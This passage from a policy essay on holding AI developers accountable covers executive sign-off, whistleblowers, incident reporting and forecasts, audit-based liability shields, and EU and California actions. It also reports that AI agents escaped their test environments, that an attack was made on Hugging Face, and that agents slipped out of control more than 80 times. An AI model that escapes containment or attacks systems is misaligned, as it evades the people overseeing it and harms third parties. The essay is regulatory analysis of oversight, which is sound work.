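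*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) reports a less welcome change. After the Act, managers relied less on accounting estimates to make profits look better and more on business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a target. The Act contained many other reforms and followed a wave of scandals, so nobody can attribute either change to signatures alone. But an AI executive who has to sign could react similarly, by making sure nobody falsifies a result while steering staff towards tests unlikely to produce a bad one.

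Prosecutors also have to prove what the executive knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Many executives now collect signatures from the managers below them before signing, which can help trace a problem to its source or only add paperwork.

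A signature means most when it covers facts the signer can check. Heron's chief executive can certify that the developer released the version it tested, that the report includes every completed test, and that staff filed the threshold before they saw the results, but can't honestly certify that the model is safe.

### Staff who report

Employees often know which tests the company skipped. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed significantly.

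Legal protection doesn't always help whistleblowers much. Moberly (2007) found that only 3.6 percent of employees who complained of retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley won at the first stage. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where those who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

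Rewarding whistleblowers at an AI developer could backfire if an employee waited for a small fault to become a big one, or disclosed a dangerous method along with the complaint. A secure government channel reduces the second risk. The EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Protection should extend to an employee who reports that a test can't support its conclusion. A rule that covers only lawbreaking would not protect an employee who objects to the thin Heron report, which broke no law.

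### Too many reports

Banks must tell the authorities about transactions that they suspect involve crime. A bank that misses one risks a heavy penalty, while a needless report costs it little and the law shields it from being sued over the filing. If *q* is the chance that silence about a transaction will later bring a penalty *F*, and a report costs *c*, the bank does better to report whenever

q > c / F

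Suppose a bank spends $100 to report a transaction and faces a $1 million penalty if it fails to report one that causes trouble. It then pays to report any transaction with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing trouble. If the penalty doubled, the bank would also report less suspicious transactions.

Takáts (2011) developed this argument in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In his model, higher fines eventually produce so many reports that investigators can't pick out the important ones. He proposed charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $900 fee would raise the threshold to 1 in 1,000.

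American banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, police or prosecutors followed up on a median of about 4 percent. That figure may be too low, because banks want a lighter duty and investigators can use a report without telling the bank. The Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) estimated that 72 percent of staff at six law-enforcement agencies used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. So the reports are valuable as a searchable collection, though most are probably worth little individually.

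There are only a few frontier developers, so regulators won't receive millions of filings from them. But one developer may run thousands of agents a day, and a heavy penalty for missing an incident could lead it to report every trivial breach of a rule. A regulator could ask for complete counts by type, with full accounts of only the most serious cases and a sample of the rest.

### Comparing incidents with the forecast

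A developer's assessment implies a forecast that later incidents can test. Bank supervisors apply this idea when they set capital requirements. A bank using its own model for trading risk forecasts a daily loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100, or about 2.5 days in 250 trading days. If its losses exceed the forecast on four days or fewer, the supervisor does not raise its capital requirement. From five to nine days, the supervisor raises the requirement step by step, and at ten it applies the full increase.

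The rule works without proof of bad faith, but it rewards overly pessimistic forecasts. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at Canadian banks. Losses should have exceeded the forecast on about 74 of those days but did so on only two. An AI developer could similarly predict so many incidents that the actual number would never exceed its forecast. Publishing the forecast helps, because the developer would then have to justify releasing a model that it expects to cause many incidents.

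Catastrophes are too rare to check an assessment by counting them, and a year without one is almost no evidence that the assessment was right, but smaller failures are common enough to count. If Heron's developer predicted that its agents would escape their test environment about twice in a year and they escaped seven times, the chance of at least seven escapes under a correct forecast would be about 0.5 percent. That assumes the escapes are independent, so one flaw that let out seven agents together should count once. An excess like this should lead to new tests and an outside review of the assessment. The developer should be penalized only if it ignored evidence, because a penalty for the excess alone would give staff a reason not to record escapes.

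| What went wrong | Consequence that fits | What keeps it from backfiring |
|---|---|---|
| The test could not support its conclusion | New test, with only limited release until the result | Deadlines for the developer and the reviewer |
| A sound test reached a wrong conclusion | Revised assessment, no penalty | The developer must report the error promptly |
| The report misstated or left out a result | Penalty, and the executive who signed must answer | The law lists what the report must contain |
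| The developer punished an employee who spoke up | Reinstatement, compensation and a penalty | A quick decision by someone outside the company |

### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for an audit

A law can also offer a benefit to developers that submit to checking. An early version of California's SB 813 would have offered a strong one, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813*. Under this "certification shield", as the law firm Pillsbury called it, courts would have had to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model at the time of an injury, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

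The governor signed a much weaker version. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A verification organization may charge the company it assesses market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the law takes effect on 1 January.

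A law-firm briefing on Mondaq says the meaning of the phrase is unclear but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause mentions only that an audit took place, not that the developer passed it. If an audit found serious faults, an injured person could therefore use it against the developer that paid for it. The clause also doesn't require a recognised verification organization to have carried out the audit.

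The argument for protection is that promising developers better treatment in court could offset their reluctance to find bad news, which Wagner described. It could also persuade developers to test when no law requires it, and it might give careful companies an advantage over careless ones. If the protection were only a presumption, an injured person could still win by showing that the developer was careless despite the certificate.

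The argument against protecting certified developers is that a lenient certificate protects them as well as a strict one and costs less, so they would shop for the easiest verifier, as bond sellers shopped for ratings. Benjamin Edelman (2011) found this pattern among websites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. Sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, had a seal that seemed to have some positive value. These findings support protecting certified developers only where the state controls how strict the certifier is.

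The objection applies more strongly to California's abandoned presumption than to the law the state passed, because a judge can now give a superficial audit little weight. But a developer can't know in advance how much an audit will help, so the law may not persuade many to seek one. If a legislature wants to offer more protection, it could limit that protection to harms the audit examined, so that an afternoon with two biologists would not protect Heron's developer in a lawsuit over a cyberattack. It could also withdraw the protection if the developer later changed the model or withheld information from the auditor.

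### What the European Commission has done

Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office mostly held technical compliance dialogues with developers, which the European Commission describes as its "first tool of choice". Mondaq gives 29 August as the date of the Office's first formal requests for information, while Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, gives 24 August. The Office sent questions on safety and security, and a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

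Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the Act, a company may leave a simple request unanswered. But according to Mondaq's briefing, a developer of a general-purpose model risks a fine for ignoring a request or answering misleadingly, up to the same maximum as for breaking the testing rules.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions covered how many incidents had happened and which of them had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com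 IA* (2026). She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission wants to know how the companies have since changed their risk assessments. This is a first step towards comparing incidents with the assessments' predictions. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the Commission to be ready to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check developers' declarations.

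In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research, and the models were in testing. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

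Staffing may limit how far the Commission can go. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter. In that report, the group judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,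 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Neither claim rests directly on SB 53, whose definition of a reportable incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, weeks before the attack, missed signs that its agents had got out. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and has answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 cases come from the company's own count and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

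OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He says in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported the filing.

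The state wants a court to order changes, which Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* says would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. That amount is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

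Other developers can reduce their exposure to the claim about misleading statements by promising less, a lesson their lawyers might also draw from the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. They can't escape a nuisance claim that way, because it depends on the danger they create. But nuisance law has no standard for a good test, so after the harm has happened, a judge would have to weigh the risk against the value of the work.

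The figure of 80 incidents could also discourage candour, because other developers may decide not to count incidents if OpenAI's own count becomes the strongest evidence against it. The state can reply that it is suing partly because OpenAI allegedly withheld details, and that full answers would have helped the company. Other developers will find that reply more convincing if a court, in setting any remedy, treats the incidents that OpenAI found and reported more leniently than those it missed or concealed.
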